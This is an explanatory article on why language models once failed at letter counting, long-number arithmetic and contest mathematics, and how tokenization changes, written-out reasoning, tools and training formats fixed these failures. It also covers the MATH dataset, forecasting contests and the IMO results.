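# AI weaknesses that collapsed quickly once developers targeted them

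## How language models handle numbers and words, and what counts as a collapsed weakness

A large language model is a computer program that predicts what comes next in a text. By repeating that prediction, it answers questions, writes code and works through mathematics problems. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on such models. From 2020 on, researchers recorded tasks at which these models did badly in ways that looked elementary. Three of the failures became well known: arithmetic with long numbers, counting the letters in a word, and competition mathematics. Scores on all three rose steeply once developers worked on them, although many observers had taken each failure as a sign of a deep limit in the technology.

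Language models can solve problems that most people find hard and still fail at tasks that most people find easy. In July 2025, an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). A year later, a model from the Chinese social-media company RedNote scored a full 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Yet *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers, describes the inability to count the r's in "strawberry" as having lasted until recently. Much of this unevenness can be explained by what a model takes in and how much work it does before each piece of output.

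### Tokens

A model receives text as a sequence of numbers rather than letter by letter. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed list. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or several digits. Barolo puts the usual length of the list at 50,000 to 200,000 entries. Most developers build it with a variant of byte-pair encoding. As *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes it, this procedure starts from single characters, merges the pair that occurs most often in a large body of text into a new token, and repeats until the list reaches a preset size. Common strings get their own tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces. The lists differ between companies, so their tokenizers can split the same word differently. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that Claude's tokenizer splits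 "antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens, while Gemini's and Grok's split it into five.

*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) gives the example of "unbelievable", which the tokenizer of GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, splits into "un", "bel" and "ievable". A person counting the e's sees twelve letters, but the model receives only three numbers, one for each token, and these don't show which letters the tokens contain. To answer correctly, the model must have learned during training that the second token has one e and the third has two, and it must then add them.

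Byte-pair encoding treats digits like any other characters, so in OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) one three-digit number might be a single token while the next was split into two. Google's PaLM and Meta's first LLaMA models avoided this by making each digit a separate token. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI gave every string of up to three digits its own token, and the tokenizer splits longer numbers into groups of three from the left.

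Cutting numbers into three-digit chunks from the left can misalign the digits in addition. In one of Singh and Strouse's examples, 8302080 becomes 830, 208, 0 and 3529456 becomes 352, 945, 6. Their sum, 11831536, is a digit longer and becomes 118, 315, 36, so none of its chunks cover the same decimal places as the chunks of the numbers being added. Commas fix this because 8,302,080 splits into 8, 302 and 080, which keeps the thousands aligned. On 90 random sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, with eight worked examples in the prompt, commas raised the accuracy of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 from 84.4% to 98.9%, and that of GPT-3.5 from 75.6% to 97.8%.

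Singh and Strouse tested whether the commas helped only by giving the model more tokens to work with. They padded the sums with extra spaces, and also tried separators that still cut the numbers into threes from the left, but neither change recovered the gain. They also considered whether commas helped because models see so many numbers written that way in training, but other separators such as "#" worked about as well in the same places. In a larger set of problems, GPT-3.5 without commas got only 8.25% of sums right when the answer was longer than both addends. In nearly all the wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. Such a regular error points to a definite procedure that breaks at a particular place, and is hard to explain as loose matching against remembered sums.

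### One pass, written steps and tools

To answer a question, a model processes all the tokens so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program around it picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Each run is called a forward pass. Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. In each layer, a token's representation gathers information from the tokens before it. Developers set the number of layers when they design the model, so each token goes through the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard.

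A single-pass answer is one that the model gives at once, without writing out steps or using tools. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the limits of such answers by treating a forward pass as a circuit of constant depth. A longer question makes the circuit wider, because there are more tokens to process in parallel, but not deeper. Depth grows only when the model writes a token and reads it back in the next pass, so an answer that comes after 500 written tokens draws on 500 passes in sequence. The intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer are called the chain of thought, or a scratchpad in early papers.

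He et al. define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit of reasonable size can reach on it. They proved that if a model's written steps are replaced with anything that does not depend on their content, such as filler, its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling, whatever its training. They tested this on a task where the input lists a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, each from a set of 60, and the answer is the single rearrangement that has the same effect as the whole sequence. Small transformers that wrote the running result after each rearrangement solved sequences of every length from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased the running results, accuracy fell to chance, one in sixty. Models that had learned to answer without steps solved only short sequences, and the length at which they failed grew with the number of layers.

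*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines how many written steps a transformer needs to solve harder problems. It builds on earlier proofs that a transformer which answers immediately cannot solve certain simple problems, such as whether a path connects two points in a network. Writing out steps helps only slightly if their number grows with the logarithm of the input length, but if it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can solve problems it otherwise could not, under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

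These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so a given model could still handle every sum or word that anyone would actually type. They also don't cover all three of the famous failures. The circuits in He and colleagues' definition can count within a single layer, so limited depth does not rule out letter counting, and the trouble with "strawberry" more likely lies in the tokens. For contest mathematics, nobody knows the limit, and the evidence is empirical. When He and colleagues erased the steps of open reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and on the AIME, an American contest, accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. That drop measures how heavily these particular models depend on their steps, and a different model might depend on them less.

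Writing out steps also helps when the difficulty comes from how text is split into tokens. When Singh and Strouse prompted GPT-3.5 to repeat each addition problem with commas in the numbers before answering, it did nearly as well as when the commas were there from the start. But a model can make mistakes in its steps. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) reports a test of OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, that did not allow tools. The model went through a string of 30 to 40 letters one character at a time and counted 27 a's instead of 26.

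Tool use avoids this kind of slip. The model writes a calculator request or a few lines of code, ordinary software runs it, and the result comes back as text. A one-line program counts letters without error, so the model only has to recognise that it needs one and copy the word into it correctly.

### How developers train a model

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in text. According to Barolo, this involves trillions of tokens and takes hundreds of days. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of a chosen task, such as worked sums. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. When answers can be checked, the reward can come from a verifier, a program or model that judges whether an answer or proof is correct.

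### The contests

Competition mathematics supplies most of the later measurements, and the contests come in two formats that test different things.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is graded only on final answers. According to the Mathematical Association of America, which runs it, students have three hours for 15 questions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A computer can grade it, and a random guess is right one time in a thousand. But a model can get a question right by spotting a pattern without proving that it holds.

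The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the IMO are proof contests. Each has six problems, worth up to seven points each, for a total of 42, and contestants get four and a half hours on each of two days. The MAA's (2024) USAMO instructions require contestants to prove every claim for full credit and allow partial credit for real progress. Graders have to read the arguments, which makes these contests slow and costly to use as tests of models. The problems are also harder than AIME questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, rated AIME questions from 2 to 6 on a ten-point difficulty scale, and USAMO and IMO problems from 7 to 9.

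The IMO has no fixed score for a gold medal. Under clause 5.6 of its *Regulations*, the jury of national team leaders and a chair decides the number of medals after marking. No more than half the contestants may receive a medal unless two thirds of the jury agree, and gold, silver and bronze should be awarded in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. Gold therefore goes to about one contestant in twelve. Myers (2026) adds in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* that since 2015 jurors have voted on proposed numbers of medals without being told the corresponding scores, which makes it harder for them to vote in their own team's interest.

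The gold-medal cutoff at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) changes with the difficulty of the exam. It was 35 points in 2025 and 29 in 2026, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) and *IMO 2026 results* (2026). Myers reports that the jury gave 72 golds in 2025, to about 11% of contestants, and 55 in 2026, to about 8%. Gemini's 35 points in 2025 were exactly enough for gold, while in 2026 a British student won gold with four complete solutions and one point on another problem. Points are therefore safer than medals for comparing systems across years.

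### Targeting and collapse

Here, targeting means that developers deliberately try to fix a known weakness through data, training rewards, prompts or tools. A weakness has collapsed if, within about two years of the start of targeting, models go from failing often to scoring near the maximum on new test items.

One requirement for a collapsed weakness is a measured failure, meaning an error rate over a defined set. For example, *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) reports GPT-4o's error rate when counting the letter r in 7,790 words. A screenshot of a chatbot miscounting the letters in "strawberry" does not qualify, because it doesn't show how often the error happens.

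A weakness also counts as collapsed only if we can see when developers began targeting it, and the evidence for this is the weakest. Developers sometimes describe their work. Luong and Lockhart state that their team trained Gemini with reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, gave it a curated collection of good solutions, and added hints on how to approach IMO problems. More often, as Barolo notes, companies keep the detailed make-up of their training data private. The first public sign of an effort can therefore come long after it began, which makes the collapse look quicker than it was. Scores can also rise without targeting. The gap in scores between sums with and without commas was about 22 points for GPT-3.5 and about 14 for GPT-4, and Singh and Strouse attribute such narrowing to model size.

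The last criterion is a near-ceiling score on fresh items. A workable threshold is 95%, above which Epoch AI considers a class of problems to pose little remaining challenge. Fresh items guard against contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. Testers can generate new sums at random, or use problems from contests held after a model's pretraining cutoff. GPT-5's cutoff is 30 September 2024, according to Barolo, and the 2025 IMO took place the following July. The IMO also requires that its problems be new and unused in any other competition.

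A six-problem contest is still a coarse measure, since one missed problem takes off almost 17% of the marks. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena project's tests of models on recent competitions, treats its proof contests as a guide to the field's progress but too small to rank models against one another. Within a year, the best models scored so high on the project's earlier set of contest tests that the tests no longer separated them.

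The two-year limit is a convention. A weakness that took thirty months to overcome would not differ in kind from one that took twenty. The limit keeps the word "collapse" from covering any improvement that eventually arrives.

### Three claims behind one rising score

"Models can now multiply" may mean that a model's single-pass answers are right more often. It may also mean that the model gets the right answer when it writes out the steps, while its immediate answers are no better than before. Or the model may be much the same, and the software around it may have gained a calculator. Any of these changes helps a person who wants a correct invoice, but a researcher who predicted that transformers could not learn multiplication was wrong only if the model itself does the multiplying.

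Testers can tell them apart by running the same items with and without room for written steps, and with and without tools. Published scores often leave these conditions vague, and *Beyond Benchmarks* lists tool configuration among the details that can make a measured score differ from a model's true ability. MathArena switches tools off for its research-level questions because web search could lead a model to the paper that contains the answer. At the IMO, human contestants may not use calculators or computers. Luong and Lockhart report that Gemini's 2025 system explored several solutions in parallel and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, so its result belongs with the improvements that depend on written steps. The IMO confirmed that the solutions were complete and correct but did not review the system that produced them, so the public has only the developer's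 description of how it worked.

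## 2020 to 2022: failures in arithmetic and contest problems, and the first forecasts

Nearly all the early tests measured single-pass answers. Models tested this way scored low on both arithmetic and contest mathematics, but the two teams that published the scores drew different conclusions about what larger models would achieve.

### Arithmetic in GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. Its largest version has 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 on ten kinds of elementary arithmetic, with 2,000 random problems of each kind. They phrased most problems as plain questions, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and accepted only exact answers. GPT-3 had no special training for these tasks. They varied the number of solved examples before the question and ran the same tests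 on smaller versions of the model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, one example | GPT-3, 50 examples | 13-billion-parameter version, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 55.5 |
| Two-digit subtraction | 58.0 | 86.4 | 98.9 | 52.4 |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 | 8.4 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 48.3 | 78.7 | 94.2 | 9.2 |
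| Four-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 | 0.4 |
| Four-digit subtraction | 7.5 | 14.0 | 26.8 | 0.4 |
| Five-digit addition | 0.65 | 3.45 | 9.3 | 0.05 |
| Five-digit subtraction | 0.8 | 3.75 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 | 7.05 |
| Three one-digit numbers, two operations | 9.75 | 14.3 | 21.3 | 9.95 |

With 50 examples in its prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, but only about a quarter of four-digit additions and fewer than one in ten five-digit ones. It got less than 30% of two-digit multiplications right. It also failed about four times in five on problems such as 6+(4*8), where it had to multiply, keep track of the result and add, all in a single pass through the network.

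Accuracy was much higher on three-digit subtraction than on three-digit addition, although most people find subtraction harder. Brown and colleagues do not explain the gap. Answer length may be part of the reason, since about half of all sums of two numbers below 1,000 have four digits, while differences never have more than three.

To check whether GPT-3 had memorised short sums from its training text, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit problems. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions, too few to account for the scores. Wrong answers often left out a carry, which they took as a sign that the model was attempting the calculation. The missing carries are weaker evidence than the search, because a model that had memorised only single-digit sums and applied them column by column would drop carries too. However, such a model would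 also fail many two-digit additions, and GPT-3 failed none.

Going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters raised accuracy on three-digit addition from 8.4% to 80.4%, which gave some support to the idea that size would solve the problem. Brown and colleagues took the partial success on four and five digits as evidence that the model had some capacity to generalise to longer numbers. Later models did improve at addition, but much larger ones still failed at multiplying longer numbers after 2022.

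The same paper includes an early test of GPT-3's trouble with letters. Brown and colleagues gave the model distorted words and asked for the originals, using 10,000 common words for each task and 100 solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3 restored about 67% of words with stray punctuation or spaces between the letters, but only 0.44% of words spelled backwards. The researchers cited tokens as an obstacle.

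### The MATH dataset

Contest problems require more than calculation. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from American school competitions, including the AIME and the easier AMC 10 and AMC 12, and split them into 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty, with AIME questions at level 5. One of the easier problems asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow ones. He can choose one all-yellow pair or six pairs of different colours, so the answer is seven.

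Each problem comes with a full written solution and one final answer in a standard format. A program can mark a model's answer by comparing it with the correct one, treating equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. This made the test easy to run, but a model could get credit for a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning, and the paper includes an example.

To see how hard the problems were for people, the Berkeley team gave 20 of them to six university students, who had an hour to solve them by hand. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and three others got between 13 and 15. A former USAMO contestant and a three-time IMO gold medallist each got 18, and the medallist's misses were all small arithmetic errors. With only six people and 20 problems, the comparison is rough, but the students scored far above the models.

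Every model scored below 10% on MATH. Four versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's smaller predecessor to GPT-3, scored between 5.4% and 6.9% after training on mathematical exercises and on MATH itself. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 5.2% with eight solved problems in its prompt. The 13-billion-parameter version scored 3.0% with the same kind of prompt and 5.6% after fine-tuning. Even on level 1 problems, the largest GPT-2 scored only about 15%.

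Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that "scaling is not currently solving MATH". They estimated that models would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40% if the relation between size and accuracy held. The GPT-2 scores roughly reproduce this figure. Going from 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, raising the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 6.9% to 40% would take about 26 more tenfold increases, or roughly 10^35 parameters. GPT-3 has fewer than 10^12.

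The calculation correctly describes the trend, but the trend was a weak basis for extrapolating so far. It came from small models that all answered in a single pass and scored within 1.5 points of one another, near the bottom of the scale. Hendrycks and colleagues made their claim conditional on the trend continuing, and they called for new algorithms to break it.

The team's own experiments also suggested that the choice of training text mattered a great deal, and that improving it could cost less than making the model larger. Before the MATH problems, the GPT-2 models had trained on AMPS, a collection of over 100,000 Khan Academy exercises and about five million that the team generated with Mathematica. With this preparation, a model of 0.1 billion parameters matched a fine-tuned GPT-3 model 130 times its size, though both scored poorly.

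By contrast, when the largest GPT-2 model wrote a full solution before its answer, accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that early errors led to more errors in the text that followed, so they expected written solutions to become useful once models stopped confusing themselves. Long solutions depend heavily on the reliability of each step. A model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, independently of the others, will get all ten right in about 35% of attempts. At 99% per step, the figure is about 90%.

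### What forecasters expected

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the Berkeley researchers behind MATH, wanted to know how quickly scores would rise, so in August 2021 his group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform for professional forecasters. The forecasters predicted the best score on each of four AI tests on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool spread over the four years (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). Forecasters submitted probability distributions as well as best guesses, and the payment rules typically used on such platforms reward honest probabilities.

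The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% in June 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high, since he thought most people would score below 50% on the test. When his group released the dataset, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

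A second forecast, about the IMO, came out of an argument between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on AI risk. Early in 2022 they estimated the chance that an AI built before the contest and working under its time limits would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put his own probability below 8% and Yudkowsky's above 16%. He also gave a 4% chance to the narrower event of an AI solving the hardest problem on one of the papers.

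The terms of the bet needed clarifying. The IMO Grand Challenge, a public contest for AI systems, required developers to release their program openly before the first day of the IMO. Yudkowsky objected that this rule could prevent a win even if the technical ability existed, and he kept his probability that the ability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano later addressed the confusion in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He wanted the bet to depend on whether an AI built before the IMO could get gold. His first probability had been below 4%, and he raised it after looking at actual problems and medal cutoffs.

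Yudkowsky's number was twice Christiano's, so a gold would double the odds in Yudkowsky's favor, which is one bit of evidence. Four contests without gold would have been much weaker evidence for Christiano, because the two men's probabilities of no gold, 92% and 84%, were close. Neither man confidently predicted gold, though Yudkowsky gave only a lower bound. In July 2025, at the last of the four contests, a version of Gemini reached the gold cutoff.

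### Scratchpads and chain of thought

The first method that raised scores was having the model write out its working. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) observed in *Show Your Work* that large models could write fluent text and even computer programs in one pass but struggled to add integers. They trained transformers to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before answering, which greatly improved performance on tasks from long addition to executing arbitrary programs. Models could also use a scratchpad after seeing only a few examples in the prompt.

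Addition shows why the steps help. Take 43,658 + 26,347. The answer is 70,005, and a model that answers at once has to write the 7 first. Whether that digit is a 7 or a 6 depends on a carry that begins in the ones column and runs through every other column. If the second number ended in 1 instead of 7, the answer would be 69,999 and all five digits would change. A scratchpad lets the model begin at the right and record each carry:

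| Column | Digits plus incoming carry | Digit written | Carry passed left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 8 + 7 = 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Tens | 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | 3 + 6 + 1 = 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten-thousands | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 7 | 0 |

Each line of the working involves at most two digits and a carry. GPT-3 could already add numbers of that size without error, but it got only 9.3% of five-digit sums right in one pass. The model still has to copy the digits into the correct columns, and it can misplace them when the numbers are long.

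*Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) tested this on sums of up to 30 digits. The researchers gave GPT-3 four worked examples. They trained two smaller models on 1,000 sums of one to five digits, then tested them on longer ones. They compared answers without steps, answers with coarse or fine steps, and a version in which GPT-3 could call small programs, an early form of tool use. They also tried labelling each digit with a marker for its position, and concluded that this might help models extend the procedure to longer numbers. This fits the idea that keeping track of columns is a separate difficulty from adding them.

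Chain-of-thought prompting applied the same idea to word problems, using everyday language where scratchpads had mostly dealt with programs and formal calculation. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) explains that an ordinary prompt contains pairs of questions and answers, and a chain-of-thought prompt adds a short passage of reasoning between the two. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two more cans. The reasoning starts with his five balls and then accounts for the new ones. The model imitates this pattern when it answers a new question.

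In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues gave eight such examples to PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM then set a new record on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, without any training on the task. The previous best was a fine-tuned GPT-3 model paired with a verifier.

Wei and colleagues found that writing out steps helps only sufficiently large models. This helps explain why the 1.5-billion-parameter model tested by Hendrycks and colleagues did worse when it did so. A small model makes so many mistakes per step that a longer solution gives it more chances to go wrong, while a large one makes few enough to benefit from the extra computation. Size therefore mattered more than the MATH trend line had suggested, but tests of immediate answers did not show the gain.

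### Minerva and the missed forecast

On 30 June 2022, the day the first Hypermind forecasts came due, Google researchers published a MATH score of 50.3% for their model Minerva. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how they took a model already trained on general text and trained it further on scientific and mathematical material. Minerva used no external tools. It also correctly answered nearly a third of more than 200 undergraduate problems in physics, biology, chemistry, economics and other sciences.

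The researchers had Minerva write out its steps, attempt each problem many times, and take the most common final answer, a procedure known as majority voting. Voting works because a problem has one correct answer and usually many different wrong ones. Suppose a model solves a problem in 35% of its attempts and spreads its mistakes evenly over a dozen other values. Over 40 attempts, the correct answer will appear about 14 times and each wrong one about twice, so the vote will almost always be right although most attempts fail. Voting does not help when the model keeps making the same mistake. Minerva's score of 50.3% therefore depends partly on voting, and would have been lower with a single attempt at each problem.

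Several things had changed since 2021, including the size of the model, its training data, the written steps and the voting. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026) mainly credits the steps and the voting for the improvement. Scores on GSM8K are consistent with this. PaLM had already reached 74.5% with written steps and a similar vote, and Minerva's extra technical training raised that only to 78.5%. The previous record on MATH belonged to a GPT-2 model that answered in one pass, so Minerva's gain there reflected all of the changes combined. Technical training may still have mattered more on MATH than on GSM8K, whose problems need less specialised mathematics.

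The forecasters had expected 12.7% for that date. In *Minerva*, a post on a forum for machine theorem proving, Wu (2022), one of the model's developers, rounded the result up to 51% and noted that the forecast had predicted such a score for 2025. Progress that was expected to take nearly four years had taken less than one.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range they could enter on some questions, which may have made them look more certain than they were. But Eli Lifland, a forecaster who published his own predictions, also missed badly. He wrote under Steinhardt's post that even with a less restrictive interface, 50.3% would very probably have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had separately paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the 2026 score, with no limits on the distribution. The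 2022 result fell at around the 75th percentile of that forecast, so the group had given only about a one-in-four chance that the 2026 score would be higher than the one reached in 2022.

The forecasts were too low partly because the Hypermind contest closed at the end of September 2021, and the scratchpad and chain-of-thought papers appeared in the following months. The MATH scores published by then came from models that answered immediately or did worse when they wrote out their steps. A commenter under Steinhardt's post argued that with so few methods tried, the forecasters should have left more room for a large jump. On LAMBADA, a test in which a model supplies the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication.

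Luck also affected the exact size of the miss. Steinhardt points out that if Google had published a day later, the official result for June 2022 would have been much lower. The result on the contest's next date would still have been a surprise. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he adds that the experts he had spoken to, himself included, had also underestimated progress. He thinks the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the forecasters, but he bases this on conversations and his own misjudgment, since no researchers had registered predictions to compare.

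Hendrycks and colleagues were right that larger models answering in the old way would not solve MATH, and right to look for new methods. Those methods came within about 15 months, and the first required only a different prompt. Scores kept rising. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) had asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus how high the record would be by 2025. The question resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025, whereas the Hypermind forecasters had expected 52% six months after that date.

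Scores also beat the forecasts on two of the contest's other three tests, a video-recognition test and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exams. The best MMLU score reached about 68% in June 2022, against a forecast of 57.1%. Progress was somewhat slower than the forecast of 70.4% on the remaining test, which measured how well programs classify images that someone has subtly altered to fool them.

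## Why multi-digit multiplication resisted larger models from 2023, and what fixed it

By 2023, larger models could do the additions that GPT-3 had gotten wrong. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, got 99 of 100 four-digit additions and all 100 five-digit additions right. Multiplication improved too, but only for short numbers. GPT-3 had gotten fewer than 30% of two-digit products right, even with 50 examples in its prompt. GPT-4 got nearly all of those right but failed on almost every product of two four-digit numbers.

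### GPT-4's accuracy by length

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and colleagues used multiplication to test how well transformers chain many small operations together. GPT-4 was right 59% of the time when multiplying two three-digit numbers. With two four-digit numbers, its accuracy fell to 4%, according to Dziri's 2023 post about the study, *Faith and fate*.

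In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to multiply numbers of up to five digits, in every combination of lengths, without asking it to show its working. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Digits in one factor | Other factor: 1 digit | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
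| 2 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 75 | 58 |
| 3 | 100 | 93 | 59 | 24 | 18 |
| 4 | 98 | 80 | 28 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 96 | 60 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy depends on the length of both factors. GPT-4 could multiply a five-digit number by a single digit almost every time, but it got about 60% right when the second factor had two digits and none when both had five. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) found nearly the same figures with 100 problems per size, 60% on 3×3 and 6% on 4×4. The same group's 2026 paper reports 43% and 13%, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but accuracy on 5×5 products was 5% or less in all three tests.

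Dziri's team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems to test whether the models had seen too few of them. The fine-tuned model did well on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on other sizes. The team also kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, because some networks begin to generalise only then, an effect called grokking. This did not help, whether or not the training examples included written steps. The models also tended to answer correctly when they had seen much of the required calculation in training. The team concluded that transformers match familiar fragments of a calculation, and that generating text one token at a time is an inherent obstacle to such tasks.

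In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied the internals of a failing model to find the obstacle. They trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, about 0.1% of the 81 million possible. It got less than 1% of new products right, and a twelve-layer version did no better. Yet both models got about 80% of the individual digits right, so their errors were concentrated in particular digit positions.

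### Why the middle digits are hard

Long multiplication sorts the products of single digits into columns. Number the digits of the factors a and b, and of their product c, from the right, starting at 0. Column k holds every product aᵢbⱼ for which i + j = k, and sₖ is the sum of that column. If rₖ₋₁ is the carry coming in from the column to the right, then

cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10

rₖ = ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁) / 10⌋

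The first line keeps the last digit of the total as the answer digit, and the second passes the rest to the left as the next carry.

In 47 × 86, column 0 holds 7 × 6 = 42, so the ones digit is 2 and the carry is 4. Column 1 holds 7 × 8 = 56 and 4 × 6 = 24, which total 84 with the carry, so the tens digit is 4 and the new carry is 8. Column 2 holds 4 × 8 = 32, which becomes 40 with the carry, so the hundreds digit is 0 and the final carry of 4 is the leading digit. The product is 4,042.

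Each answer digit depends on every single-digit product in its own column and the columns to its right. Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves sixteen such products. The ones digit depends on one of them, the tens digit on three, the hundreds digit on six, and the next three digits on ten, thirteen and fifteen. The leading digit in principle depends on all sixteen, but the first digits of the two factors usually narrow it to a few values.

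Changing one digit of a factor can change most digits of the product. For example, 8331 × 5015 is 41,779,965, and 8341 × 5015 is 41,830,115. The first two digits and the last digit stay the same, but all five between them change. Dziri reports that models often got the first and last digits of a product right and the rest wrong.

GPT-4's tokens make the problem harder. It writes long numbers from the left in chunks of three digits, so it has to produce the first three digits of an eight-digit product at once, before it has written anything about the lower digits that affect them.

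Bai and colleagues tracked the training error for each answer digit separately. The model learned the ones, tens and leading digits almost immediately, then the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits between the hundreds and leading digits, although they were the only remaining source of error and training kept adjusting the model to reduce it. To see which inputs the model was using, the researchers changed one digit of a factor at a time and measured how the model's scores for each answer digit shifted. The scores for the middle digits did not respond properly to changes in the earlier digits of the factors.

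Part of the reason may be that a model gains little from computing only some of the products behind a middle digit. If it handled everything that goes into the thousands digit except the product a₁b₂, that product could still shift the digit to any value from 0 to 9. The model's best guess would be that the product ends in 0, which is true for only 27 of the 100 pairs of digits. Training makes small adjustments that each reduce the error a little, and here the error hardly falls until the model combines all the products at once.

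The UChicago Data Science Institute's account of the work goes further than the evidence when it states that such a model stays trapped no matter how large it is or how long it trains. Bai and colleagues tested only up to twelve layers, on a small training set. MathGLM, a two-billion-parameter model built for arithmetic, reached 95% on 4×4-digit products without written steps. Size and a great deal of task-specific training did help, but the remedies below achieved more with far smaller models.

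### Rewriting the numbers

The simplest remedies change how digits appear in the training text, but giving each digit its own token was not enough. *Faith and Fate* reports that GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, still failed on 3×3 products after training on 90 million examples with single-digit tokens. Shen and colleagues also used single-digit tokens to train a model the size of GPT-2 Small on 300,000 problems with factors of one to five digits, and it got only 8% of 4×4 products right.

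They then tried two more changes. Zero-padding means writing every factor with the same number of digits, so that 1001 becomes 01001. A transformer receives a separate signal for each token's position, and without padding, the position of a factor's ones digit varies with the length of the numbers. Reversing means writing the product from the ones digit upwards, so that the answer to 73,866 × 1,001, which is 73,939,866, becomes 66893937. The table gives the model's accuracy, in percent, on factors of equal length.

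| Training format | 3×3 | 4×4 | 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 67 | 8 | 1 |
| Zero-padded | 86 | 73 | 59 |
| Product reversed | 100 | 28 | 2 |
| Padded and reversed | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With both changes, and with training problems of up to 15 digits, a model of this size got at least 99% of answers right for every combination of factor lengths up to 12 digits, without writing out any working. Accuracy fell to 84% on 15×15 products, and results for long numbers were poor when Shen and colleagues raised the training maximum to 20 digits.

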